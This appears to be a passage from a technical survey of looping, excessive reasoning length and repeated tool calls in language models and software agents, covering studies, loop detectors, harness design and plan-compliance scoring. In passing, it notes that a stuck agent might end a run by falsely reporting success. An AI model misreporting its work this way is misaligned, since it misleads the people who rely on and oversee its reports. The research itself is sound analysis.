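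The two problems can also combine, so that a model gives the highest probability to a path it has already found to be wrong. In one version, the map had ten paths. The training walks took the right one with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. At first the model could not distinguish the ten paths. Once it had tried a wrong path and come back, it could identify that path as one of the four wrong ones in the training walks, and so give it probability 0.125. The other nine shared the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the path that had already failed became the most likely single choice. Pipis and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the heavy looping and 15% success they saw at temperature zero, compared with about 80% success at temperature 1.

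### Why loops persist

Once a loop has begun, it tends to strengthen. In both AIME examples, the probability of the model's most likely next token rose towards 1 as the repetition continued, making the model less and less likely to leave the loop. Pipis and colleagues produced the same effect on the maps by adding looping walks to the training examples, at a rate of one in a thousand. These were too few to change how the model began a walk. But when its context already contained a loop, the text resembled those rare examples, and continuing the loop became the best prediction. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns from the junction to the start rose from about 6 to 34. Without the looping examples, the model's confidence in going back did not build up in this way. Real training data contains some pages that repeat the same text many times, and the researchers suggest that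 these could have a similar effect.

On the divisibility problem, QwQ-32B's success depended on the text it was given. When it took over from the student at the first contradiction, it spotted the mistake and solved the problem in all five attempts. When it took over later, after the student had looped several times and was repeating a line of sums, it fell into the same loop in all five attempts. This resembles Sinha and colleagues' finding that models do worse after researchers insert mistakes into the record of their work, and it suggests that an agent could loop because of its history even on a step it would manage from a clean start.

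### What a higher temperature does

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature, partly to avoid loops. At temperature T, a model picks each option with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability it has learned. For the model that gives 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each of five steps forward, this means:

| Temperature | Chance of going back |
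|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 30% |

At temperature 1 the model can escape the loop, but it assigns the right step a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.7 in its training examples. If a wrong step always returns it to the same point, it will need about seven attempts on average to take the right one. A model that had learned the 0.7 probability exactly would need between one and two.

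On the harder maps, with training walks that sometimes explored a wrong path, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. Where the model's errors were small, as with the five equally good paths, its walks were almost exactly the right length. The OpenThinker3 students' results were more like those on the harder maps. At high temperatures the students mostly stopped looping but still wrote longer answers than their teacher. Loops and excess length may therefore result from the same weakness, with the temperature determining which one a user sees.

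A reader later found a fault in how Pipis and colleagues had trained their map models. They retrained the models, and the map figures here are the corrected ones. The fault did not affect the tests on AIME problems.

### Circular reasoning before repeated words

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops using problems chosen to provoke them. Its test set, LoopBench, has 700 items in seven groups. Three groups require long arithmetic, such as calculating square roots to as many as 500 decimal places. The other four require a model to keep track of many steps or possibilities, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or logical paradoxes. The instructions forbid the model to skip any step, which may itself encourage repetition, so the loop rates on LoopBench are a poor guide to ordinary use. The same models looped on at most 10% of AIME 2025 problems.

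The team counted numerical loops, in which the model repeats a string of digits, and statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. Numerical loops were common in every type of model. Statement loops were frequent in many models with reasoning training but almost absent from those without it. This fits Pipis and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning models loop more because their training text contains so much restating and backtracking. Commercial models looped less often, but Claude Opus 4.1, for example, still looped on just under 5% of items with its reasoning switched on, nearly always in digits.

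Duan and colleagues report no significant link between loops and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. However, Duan and colleagues' own figures suggest that whether there is a link depends on the kind of loop.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% |
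| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, statement loops become rarer as models grow, but numerical loops do not, and in Qwen3 they become more common. The loops that Pipis and colleagues describe on AIME problems are mostly repeated sentences, so the two sets of results may agree more closely than their conclusions do. Three sizes in each of two families is a small sample, though. The differences between families are also larger than those within them, which again suggests that training matters as well as size.

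To study how a statement loop develops, Duan and colleagues took the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token, and averaged them over each sentence. They then sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, so that sentences with similar content tended to fall together. In the loops they examined, the model began cycling through the same few ideas, in different words, before any wording repeated. Just before the wording began to repeat, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent and received more of the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next. Once the repetition had started, the model's attention concentrated on the most recent text, which by then consisted of copies.

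Duan and colleagues also provide a comparison between looping and normal text, which Luo and colleagues' argument about locking lacked. In the loops, token entropy fell suddenly almost to zero when the repetition began.

If circular meaning comes first, a monitor might stop a loop before it starts. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score x, which is higher when the hidden states resemble those seen in loops. They then kept a running total,

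Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in normal text. One odd sentence barely moves the total, but a series of suspicious ones drives it up, and the monitor raises an alarm when it stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models it caught between 64% and 76% of loops in advance, typically about 40 to 50 sentences early. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers.

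The test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal answers, but loops are rarer in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers will loop, and the monitor detects 74% of loops with a false alarm rate of 24%, the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model. It would correctly flag 37 answers and wrongly flag 228, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. That could be acceptable if an alarm only prompted the model to reconsider, but not if it ended the run. Agents can also repeat actions while their reasoning looks new each time, and detecting that requires comparing tool calls.

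### Measuring excess length

An answer can be far too long without repeating itself, so counting duplicate text can miss verbosity. Measuring verbosity requires an estimate of how much text the task needed.

One way to measure excess length is to collect many answers to the same problem and use the shortest correct one as the standard. If that answer has 1,200 tokens and another correct answer has 9,000, the second has 7,800 tokens of excess. The method is simple, but the shortest answer may have been a lucky guess, and collecting more answers tends to lower the minimum, which increases the measured excess of the others. The method also gives no standard for a problem the model never solves.

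Another way to test for excess length is to limit the length of answers and measure how much accuracy falls. If a model does equally well with a quarter of the space, it did not need the rest. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, compared two limits using two DeepSeek models on 150 mathematics problems. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 5 of 300 answers ran out of space before giving a result. With 8,192 tokens, none did, and three of the five were correct. Overall accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

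Three Qwen models ran out of space more often at the lower limit, in 49 of 450 answers, but never on multiple-choice science questions. Yang and Hou did not test the Qwen models on the mathematics problems with a higher limit, so those 49 answers could have been rambling or nearly finished. Running out of space does not show that an answer was longer than necessary. Yang and Hou also switched off the models' extended reasoning, where most excess length would occur.

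Small differences in accuracy can also come from the marking. At the lower limit, an automatic marker scored DeepSeek 7.9 points below Qwen on mathematics. After three language models rechecked some of the answers it had marked wrong, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. The recheck covered a larger share of DeepSeek's answers, so neither figure establishes which models were better. Because marking can change scores this much, a loss of a few points under a length limit is weak evidence about verbosity.

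### Useful checking and waste

Neither measure shows which part of a long answer was unnecessary. A model that goes back over its work may be catching an error or only wasting time, and a token count doesn't distinguish the two. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separates them using the answers a model commits to along the way. Reasoning models often write something like "the answer is 42" and then carry on. If 42 is correct, the later reasoning did harm if it changed the answer from 42 to 40, and was useful if it changed the answer from 40 to 42.

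A check that confirms a right answer is harder to judge. One such check may be a sensible precaution, since the model could not have known beforehand that it would change nothing, but a fifth check of the same sum is harder to justify. Lee and colleagues cite work by Long and colleagues in which much of the models' reasoning consisted of checks that rarely found errors, and suppressing these checks reduced token use by about 20%.

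They also looked for signs of waste in 960 answers to AIME 2024 problems from a small Nvidia model, Nemotron-4B. Longer answers were less accurate, but hard problems both need more work and produce more errors, so comparing answers of similar length is a better test. Among the shortest fifth, wrong answers recalculated the same numbers 14.6 times per 100 words, against 4.9 for right answers. The gap persisted in every group except the longest answers. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" were equally frequent in right and wrong answers. Answers of similar length can still come from problems of different difficulty, and a hard problem could produce both more recalculation and more wrong answers even if the recalculation did no harm.

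### Whether training rewards length

Many developers train reasoning models by letting them attempt a problem repeatedly and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Lee and colleagues describe a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem. Each answer's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

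The basic reward does not depend on length, so a correct answer of 9,000 tokens receives as much as one of 1,200. The formula also divides each answer's advantage by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised by about 0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens by a tenth of that. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, because each token gets a larger share of the credit. The formula is thus biased towards length mainly on problems the model fails to solve. Lee and colleagues report that, in earlier work, a variant called DR-GRPO shortened incorrect answers by replacing the division by length with a constant. This supports the idea that training contributes to verbosity, but does not show how much of a typical model's excess length comes from this bias.

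Rewarding brevity directly can reduce accuracy on some problems. When Lee and colleagues added a bonus for short correct answers to GRPO, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems barely changed (56.9% against 57.0%), but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8% to 58.5%. Their own method, DASH, divides each answer at the points where the model commits to a result. If an answer reaches the correct result, 42, confirms it and then changes to 40, GRPO penalises every token because the final result is wrong. DASH credits the reasoning that reached and confirmed 42, with less credit for each further confirmation, and penalises only the part that led to 40.

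Combined with DR-GRPO, DASH raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%, although Lee and colleagues claim the best result there in their conclusion. The model abandoned its approach 41% less often but pointed out contradictions in its own work 13% more often, which Lee and colleagues interpret as productive checking. That interpretation fits two of the three problem sets where the model pointed out more contradictions, but on the third, AIME 2025, accuracy fell.

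The answers also stayed almost exactly the same length, so a measure based on length would have shown no improvement, even though DASH changed how the model used its tokens.

### Overthinking in software agents

Instead of reasoning further, an agent can act and see what happens, just as a programmer can often run code rather than work out whether it will run correctly. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines overthinking in agents as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback.

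They describe three forms of overthinking. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and hardly acts. In rogue actions, it issues a chain of dependent commands at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In premature disengagement, it stops based on its own prediction of the outcome, without testing it. Only analysis paralysis necessarily involves a lot of text, so an agent that gives up after three lines can still be overthinking by this definition.

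One study examined 4,018 traces from 19 models working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trace for overthinking from 0 to 10. Four experts separately scored 20 of the traces, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's, although 20 is a small sample for checking the method. Models that overthought more fixed fewer bugs, and reasoning models scored nearly three times as high for overthinking as other models.

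The link between overthinking and failure could have a trivial cause. Claude was not told whether each repair had worked, but it read the whole trace, and an agent that stops without testing its repair is likely to fail whatever the reason. Difficult faults might also cause both overthinking and failure. One of the team's experiments controls for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same fault. OpenAI's o1, set to low reasoning effort, repaired 21.0% of the faults. When the researchers ran it twice on each fault and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, the rate rose to 27.3%. Choosing between the two at random would have left it at about 21%. The score therefore helps predict which attempt at a given fault will succeed. This does not prove that overthinking caused the failures, since an agent that is already stuck may fall back on planning.

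The same experiment shows why overthinking and long reasoning need separate measures. More reasoning helped o1, which repaired 29.1% of the faults at high effort, well above its result at low effort. The high-effort runs cost $1,400 in total, against $400 for one set of low-effort runs and $800 for two. Three low-effort attempts per fault, again keeping the one with the lowest overthinking score, reached 30.3% and still cost less than the single high-effort attempt. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the researchers had to judge the model by its actions alone.

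More reasoning does not always help agents. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 108 office and technical tasks across 32 applications, such as marking homework received by email. GPT-5 completed 30.6% of the tasks at its standard setting and 29.0% at high reasoning effort, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Li and colleagues suggest that new observations matter more than longer reasoning in such tasks. But GPT-5 took about 19 turns per task at either setting, so the extra reasoning did not replace actions or improve them enough to raise the completion rate.

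## Measurements of repeated tool calls and how to detect them

Tool calls are easier to compare than reasoning because software can check whether two calls have the same tool name and arguments. But this check can flag repeated calls that are not part of a loop, and it misses loops in which no two calls are identical.

### Definitions of a repeated call

The simplest rules count calls to the same tool with the same arguments. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counted three such calls in a row as repetition and found it in 12.4% of one unnamed model's runs. In one run, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times. The calls alone don't show whether it was looping or moving to a new place each time.

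*DeLoop* (2026) therefore compares results as well. Let aₜ be the call at step t and oₜ its result, and let κ be a function that removes differences in formatting between calls. Each step then has a signature

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ).

A step counts as looping if an earlier step in the run had the same signature. The loop rate is the percentage of runs with at least one looping step. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searches three times without marking anything, so the search tool returns the same coordinates each time, and the last two searches count as looping.

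An agent that is sensibly waiting can still count as looping under this definition, for example if it keeps checking a slow build and reads "still running" each time. Longer runs also have more chances to contain a loop, so loop rates are hard to compare between short and long tasks.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) checks an action before the agent carries it out, so there is no result to compare. It pairs the proposed action with a short description of the current state, including details such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are possible. The description leaves out the step number and the history because these change at every step, even in a loop. Trying a door again after picking up a key would not count as a repeat, because what the agent is carrying has changed.

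*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loops from failures to react to feedback. Its dataset includes text adventures, where a loop means repeating the same action in the same room during a stretch without progress, and feedback blindness means repeating an action after the game has responded negatively to it. An agent that keeps walking from a yard to an office and back is in a loop, even if the game never responds negatively. A rule that looks for consecutive repeats would miss this loop because the agent never makes the same move twice in a row.

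An agent that tries a locked door five times fits both definitions. This overlap may partly explain why two models that labelled the text adventures separately agreed only weakly on the type of failure (kappa = 0.30). A human expert settled the disagreements about serious failures.

### How the harness affects repetition

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* provides the clearest evidence that a harness can cause repeated calls. Four models had to answer questions by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. In the step-by-step mode, the model chose one call at a time and read each result before choosing the next. In the whole-plan mode, it wrote out all the calls at the start. The harness then ran them in order and prompted the model again only when a call failed. Both modes used the same tools and the same worked examples in the prompt.

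The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Flash. The repetition columns show the share of tasks in which the model made two or more identical calls.

| Dataset | Repetition, step by step | Repetition, whole plan | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 10.0% | 0.1% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| GrailQA | 29.3% | 1.9% | 69.1% | 84.5% |
| WebQSP | 5.5% | 0.6% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
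| GraphQ | 35.8% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| HotpotQA, combined questions | 45.5% | 5.9% | 51.9% | 54.5% |

Repetition rose when the tools worked less well. When the researchers limited the Wikipedia search to the top-ranked document instead of the usual ten, Gemini-3-Flash repeated a call in 66.9% of tasks in the step-by-step mode and 13.9% in the whole-plan mode.

The same model seldom repeated calls in the whole-plan mode, so it was evidently able to choose a different call after a failure. The harness therefore brought out the tendency behind the high rates in the other mode. Some of the gap may arise simply because a harness that queries the model less often gives it fewer chances to repeat a call.

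The effect also depended on the model. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of the HotpotQA tasks when it worked step by step and 6.3% when it planned ahead, but its rate never exceeded 3.2% on the other datasets. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B stayed below 3% on every dataset, and Qwen3-235B usually repeated calls slightly less often when it worked step by step. Only the two reasoning models had high rates, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

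The researchers suggest two explanations but tested neither. A model that the harness consults only after a failure has fewer chances to retry hastily, and a model that has to write out every remaining step may rethink its approach. A published trace points to a third possibility. In it, the agent had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. Its searches failed, and the fourth was identical to the third. Each time, its reasoning read as if it were just starting the task. On the second attempt, for example, it wrote "I'm starting by investigating the first question".

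In the study's formal description, the model chooses each call based on the question and its earlier calls and results, with no mention of its earlier reasoning. If the harness discarded that reasoning, the model would have had to work out at every step what it had been trying to do. The bug in Claude Code that cleared old reasoning produced similar symptoms.

More repetition did not always come with lower accuracy. GPT-5-mini scored 59.3% on the HotpotQA tasks in the step-by-step mode and 60.5% in the whole-plan mode, despite the large difference in repeated calls. Modern models can answer many of those questions without searching, so a wasted search may do little harm. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on GrailQA and GraphQ was 15 to 17 points lower when it repeated more calls.

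### Loops in failed and successful runs

A failed run can end in a loop that did not cause the failure. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 small web tasks, such as setting a slider or choosing a date. People needed a median of two steps, and the agents could take up to 20. Of 8,864 failed runs by five models, 55.8% ended with the agent repeating an action.

Guan and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, such as losing an open menu before confirming a choice or clicking the wrong one of several similar items. Loops occurred at similar rates across the categories, in roughly 48% to 67% of runs. They conclude that agents loop because something else has already stopped them. In one run, an agent had to drag a meter to 42%. The bar was only about 100 pixels wide, and the agent made smaller and smaller adjustments until it ran out of steps at about 28%.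 It had interpreted the instruction correctly and found the right meter, but could not work out how far to drag.

This conclusion follows partly from the classification rules, under which a loop counts as the cause only when no more specific explanation fits. Loops were labelled the cause in 11.2% of failures. The labels are also uncertain, since Claude Opus 4.8 changed five of the 20 it rechecked against the full record. In at least one of those cases, the agent had seemed to have trouble setting a value but was actually in a loop, repeatedly moving the control the wrong way.

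The test may have prolonged some of the repetition. An agent that had to reorder cards on a board misread the target order, decided that the cards already matched it and spent all 20 steps announcing that it had finished. These announcements did not end the run. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a similar case in which an agent announced at turn 71 that it was giving up, then announced it again.

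Successful runs contain repetition too. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) used the MAST categories to label runs by agents that diagnose faults in large computer systems from logs and other records. For Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so its mere presence was a poor sign that a run would fail. Incorrect verification, in which an agent wrongly approves its own result, appeared in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones.

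Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition is a natural part of exploring. But they report that most of the repeated tool calls in their data were failed calls that the agent ran again without correcting them, and they found no case of an agent usefully re-examining the same data. These findings are compatible if agents often get out of loops. For example, an agent that runs a badly written query three times before correcting it can still find the fault, even though the repetition was useless. The MAST label can also cover a repeated step that uses different calls. The length of a loop and whether the agent gets out of it probably predict failure better than whether a loop occurred.

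### How detectors work

A step limit is the simplest protection and guarantees that a run ends. But AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* points out that it cannot distinguish a stuck agent from one making progress on a long task. With a limit of 200 steps, an agent that gets stuck at step 10 wastes the remaining 190.

Most harnesses that go further compare recent calls. The detector stores each call, often as a hash, a short code computed from the data so that identical inputs always give identical codes. It then counts matches. The library described in Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* reacts by default to the third identical call in a row, for example when an agent reads the same file three times. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, also takes the results into account. The rules in OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* include:

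- the same action with the same result, four or more times
- the same action ending in an error, three or more times
- three or more messages in a row from the agent without user input or meaningful progress
- two different pairs of action and result that alternate for six or more cycles

OpenHands applies these rules only to events since the user's last message, so if the user asks the agent to try again, its earlier attempts don't count. The rule for alternating pairs would eventually catch an agent walking between the yard and the office, but a count of consecutive identical calls would not. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), for example, describes a harness in which any call with different arguments resets the count, so an agent that alternated between two useless calls would never reach the limit.

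Exact matching also fails when an agent changes a word. In the Schlesinger trace, the second search was "What were the occupations of director John Schlesinger?" and the third left out "director". A detector can catch such repeats by measuring the similarity of two calls, for instance by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both. These two searches share 7 of 8 words, a similarity of 0.88. But if the agent then asked the same question about director Barbara Albert, that search would share 6 of 10 words with the second one, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would treat a useful new search as a repeat.

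Other detectors check whether anything has changed. zeptoclaw, a small personal assistant with public code, keeps hashes of the last eight screens and looks for three identical ones in a row. It also looks for an action that occurs three times in the last eight. Such checks depend on what goes into the hash. If a screen hash included a clock, the screen would appear to change every minute even if the agent had achieved nothing.

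Finally, a detector can use a language model to identify loops. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, first uses a fixed rule to check whether the next action would extend a repetitive pattern. If so, a model receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action, and judges whether the agent is stuck. The rule reduces the number of model calls, but the model never checks loops that the rule misses.

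The judge in *CANDID* is the same model that chose the action. AutoControl's documentation advises against relying on this, on the grounds that a model usually cannot detect its own loop, but it gives no measurements. Huang and colleagues provide indirect evidence. GPT-4.1 was correct 94% of the time when asked whether a recorded run had room for improvement, but nearly every run in their dataset did, so always answering yes would also have scored well. When shown the exact steps where something had gone wrong, GPT-4.1 identified the type of failure correctly 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%. Classifying a failure is harder than spotting a loop, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a judge would detect loops.

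### Two detectors on one trace

Suppose two detectors monitor an agent working on the outdated test in the billing program. One raises an alarm at the third identical call in a row. The other, which measures progress, does so at the third identical result in a row.

| Step | Call | Result | Identical calls | Identical results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Database starting, 20% | | |
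| 2 | Run the tests | Database starting, 60% | | |
| 3 | Run the tests | One failure: expected 19.99, got 20.00 | False alarm | |
| 4 | Search the manual for "rounding" | No matches | | |
| 5 | Search the manual for "rounding rule" | No matches | | |
| 6 | Search the manual for "rule for rounding" | No matches | Miss | Correct alarm |

The first three calls were sensible because the database was starting up, and the third returned the information the agent needed. The last two searches were pointless because a manual that does not contain the word "rounding" cannot contain a longer phrase that includes it. The detector that compares results classifies both cases correctly, whereas the one that compares calls flags the sensible calls and misses the pointless searches.

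Small changes to the example would make the progress detector fail. If the search tool had added the time it took to each reply, such as "No matches (0.41 s)", every result would have looked new and the detector would have missed the loop. If the agent had instead searched three different manuals for "rounding", each reply would have ruled out one manual, but the detector would have raised a false alarm. OpenHands' rule for repeated actions requires the call and the result to match four times, so it would avoid the false alarm at step 3 but miss the pointless searches.

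### Loops with no limit in the code

Some harnesses have no effective limit on repeated calls. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's source code for such cases without running the agent. It looks for "infinite agentic loops", which are paths by which a program can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent with nothing certain to stop it.

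IAL-Scan first translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data and limits, because developers build agents with different libraries and a loop may be defined in a library's settings rather than written out in the program. It then builds a graph of how these parts connect and looks for cycles that include costly calls or make the stored history grow. For each cycle, it checks whether a limit actually applies. For example, a cap on one agent's turns is not enough if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.

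The researchers scanned 6,549 public projects and found 340 suspicious cycles. GPT-5.5 then filtered out the ones that looked harmless, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Without the filter, the tool would have raised 272 false alarms instead of 6.

The most common fault, with 17 cases, was retrying without limit after an error. In one project, a planning program requested a plan from a model. If the reply was malformed, the program ignored the error and repeated the request until it got a well-formed reply. Another 16 cases were loops that continued as long as the model kept requesting tools, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

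"Confirmed" here means that the code allows an endless loop, not that one has ever occurred. The planning program would work normally with a model that always wrote well-formed plans, so the failure results from both the model's behaviour and the missing limit. The developer can add a limit without changing the model. The 47 projects make up 0.7% of those scanned, but the search could have missed some faults. It also deliberately excludes cases where an agent's lack of progress can't be seen in the code. For example, a program with a limit of 1,000 turns would pass even if its agent spent 990 of them repeating one search.

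### Recovery after detection

When a detector flags repeated calls, the harness can warn the model, block the action, call in another model or end the run. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* inserts a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run at eight if the calls are failing in the same way. Every condition in that study used the same detector, so comparing them can't show how much the detector helped.

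Blocking repeated calls also requires a limit on the run itself. According to OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, which lets developers choose a response for each length of loop, a model can keep requesting a blocked call forever unless something stops the run. *CANDID* blocks the repeated action and also prevents the agent from declaring the task finished during recovery, since a stuck agent might otherwise exit the loop by falsely reporting success. This restriction could also prevent an agent that had finished from reporting it.

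OpenRouter can also hand the next turn to a stronger model and then return to the cheaper one. *Stop Going in Circles* uses a similar method, in which a language model takes over from a simpler decision model for at most two actions. The timing of the handover probably matters, because in a test by Pipis and colleagues, QwQ-32B avoided a weaker model's loop only when it took over early. A harness that switches to a stronger model may therefore also need to remove the repeated steps from the context.

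A developer can instead let ordinary software choose the agent's next step. Jha and colleagues built an agent in which software decides which part of a computer system to examine, and the model only judges the evidence about that part. The software examines each part at most five times by default, with at least two examinations of other parts in between. The agent's score for reaching the right diagnosis in most repeated runs was, on average, about seven times that of ordinary agents. The design also changed how the agent gathered evidence and revised its conclusions, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from limiting repetition.

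Huang and colleagues tested whether lessons from past failures prevent new ones. They gave an agent the record of an earlier failure, often followed by unrelated records, then placed the agent in a run just before the point where the same type of failure had occurred. In the text adventures, an agent using Qwen3-32B without such lessons repeated the failure 3.31 times on average. The average fell to 1.89 with Reflexion, in which the model writes criticisms of its own past runs, and rose to 4.72 with MemRL, which retrieves stored memories of earlier runs.

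With GPT-4.1, MemRL reduced the average from 1.74 to 1.27, but EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt after each run, increased it to 2.32, although it had helped Qwen3-32B. These averages cover all types of failure, including loops, and come from an automatic rule that matched agreed human and model judgements in 82% of the cases checked. Huang and colleagues also found that lessons were strongly associated with avoiding a failure only when the model had identified the earlier failure completely correctly. Each model did so in fewer than 30% of the recorded runs.

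## Comparisons of agents' plans with their actions

An agent's actions can depart from three kinds of statement about what it should do:

- the instructed plan, which a developer writes into the prompt
- the declared plan, which the agent writes before it starts work
- the reasoning for a single step, which the agent writes just before it acts (MAST's reasoning-action mismatch is of this kind)

Suppose a developer tells an agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it. The agent says it will read the code and then fix the bug, and does so. It has departed from the developer's plan but followed its own. If it then writes that it should run the tests before submitting, but submits without running them, its action also contradicts its reasoning for that step.

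### How to score compliance with an instructed plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 traces of SWE-agent repairing real bugs from SWE-bench Verified and a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. The agent ran on four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in code. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a four-phase plan. The agent is to find and read the relevant code (navigation), write a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), patch the code, and run that test and new ones to check the repair (validation).

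The researchers wrote a program that assigns each action to a phase. Opening a file counts as navigation, and editing the application counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests falls outside the plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions without seeing the program's labels, and all three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.99, using a version of the statistic for more than two annotators).

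Let Φ be the set of m phases in the plan and T the set of phases that appear in the trace. The compliance score combines three measures:

coverage = |Φ ∩ T| / m

order = L / m

fidelity = m / |Φ ∪ T|

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Here L is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order. In one run, the agent started on a reproduction test at step 1, first read the code at step 5, patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. Listed in the planned order, the first appearances are 5, 1, 8 and 10. Three of them (1, 8 and 10) are in rising order, so the order measure is 3/4 and compliance is about 0.91. Skipping one phase lowers both coverage and order, which reduces compliance to about 0.83.

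### When a good reason lowers the score

Suppose the billing program is at fault this time and returns 19.99 instead of 20.00. A developer gives three agents the standard plan.

Agent A reads the code, writes a test that shows the wrong total, corrects the rounding and runs the test again. Agent B reads the code and changes the rounding straight away. It then writes a test for a different amount, which the bug never affected, and the test passes. Agent C reads the code and finds that the project already has a failing test for this amount. It notes that a second test would add nothing, runs the existing one, corrects the rounding and writes new tests for other amounts.

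| Agent | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: skips reproduction without a reason | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| C: uses the existing test and explains why | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

C scores lower than B, even though B made a mistake and C made a sensible revision, because running an existing test counts as an extra phase and the formulas don't account for reasons. C stated a good reason for its departure, so the departure is not a plan-execution mismatch. Liu and colleagues themselves advise developers to use compliance as a signal to look more closely, not to maximise it.

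### What happened when the plan changed

The team ran the agents with eight versions of the plan. The table describes the effects on SWE-bench Verified.

| Plan | Effect compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | All four models solved fewer problems; the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and largest for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | All four solved fewer problems |
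| No validation phase | GPT-5 mini did much worse, DeepSeek-V3 only slightly |
| Existing tests at the start and end | Small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, a larger one for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 problems instead of 191; Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved somewhat fewer |
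| Standard plan, repeated every five steps | All four solved more problems |

Without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the four standard phases in order, and GPT-5 mini often did the same but skipped reproduction. A high compliance score can therefore come from a routine the model learned in training, so it does not show that the model was following the plan. The plan's wording did have some effect. Both models could write tests that reproduced bugs, but they did so less consistently when the plan left out the reproduction phase than when they had no plan.

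Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this. In 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended, and it did the same in 413 runs when the only change was an added summary. These formatting failures are little indication of whether it could follow the plan.

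A plan can also make an agent perform worse. Each model solved between 11 and 34 problems without a plan that it had failed with one. Much of this was chance, and between 4 and 16 problems per model remained after the researchers excluded those with inconsistent results. On the remaining problems, the agent with a plan followed its instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although the solution may have been in its training data.

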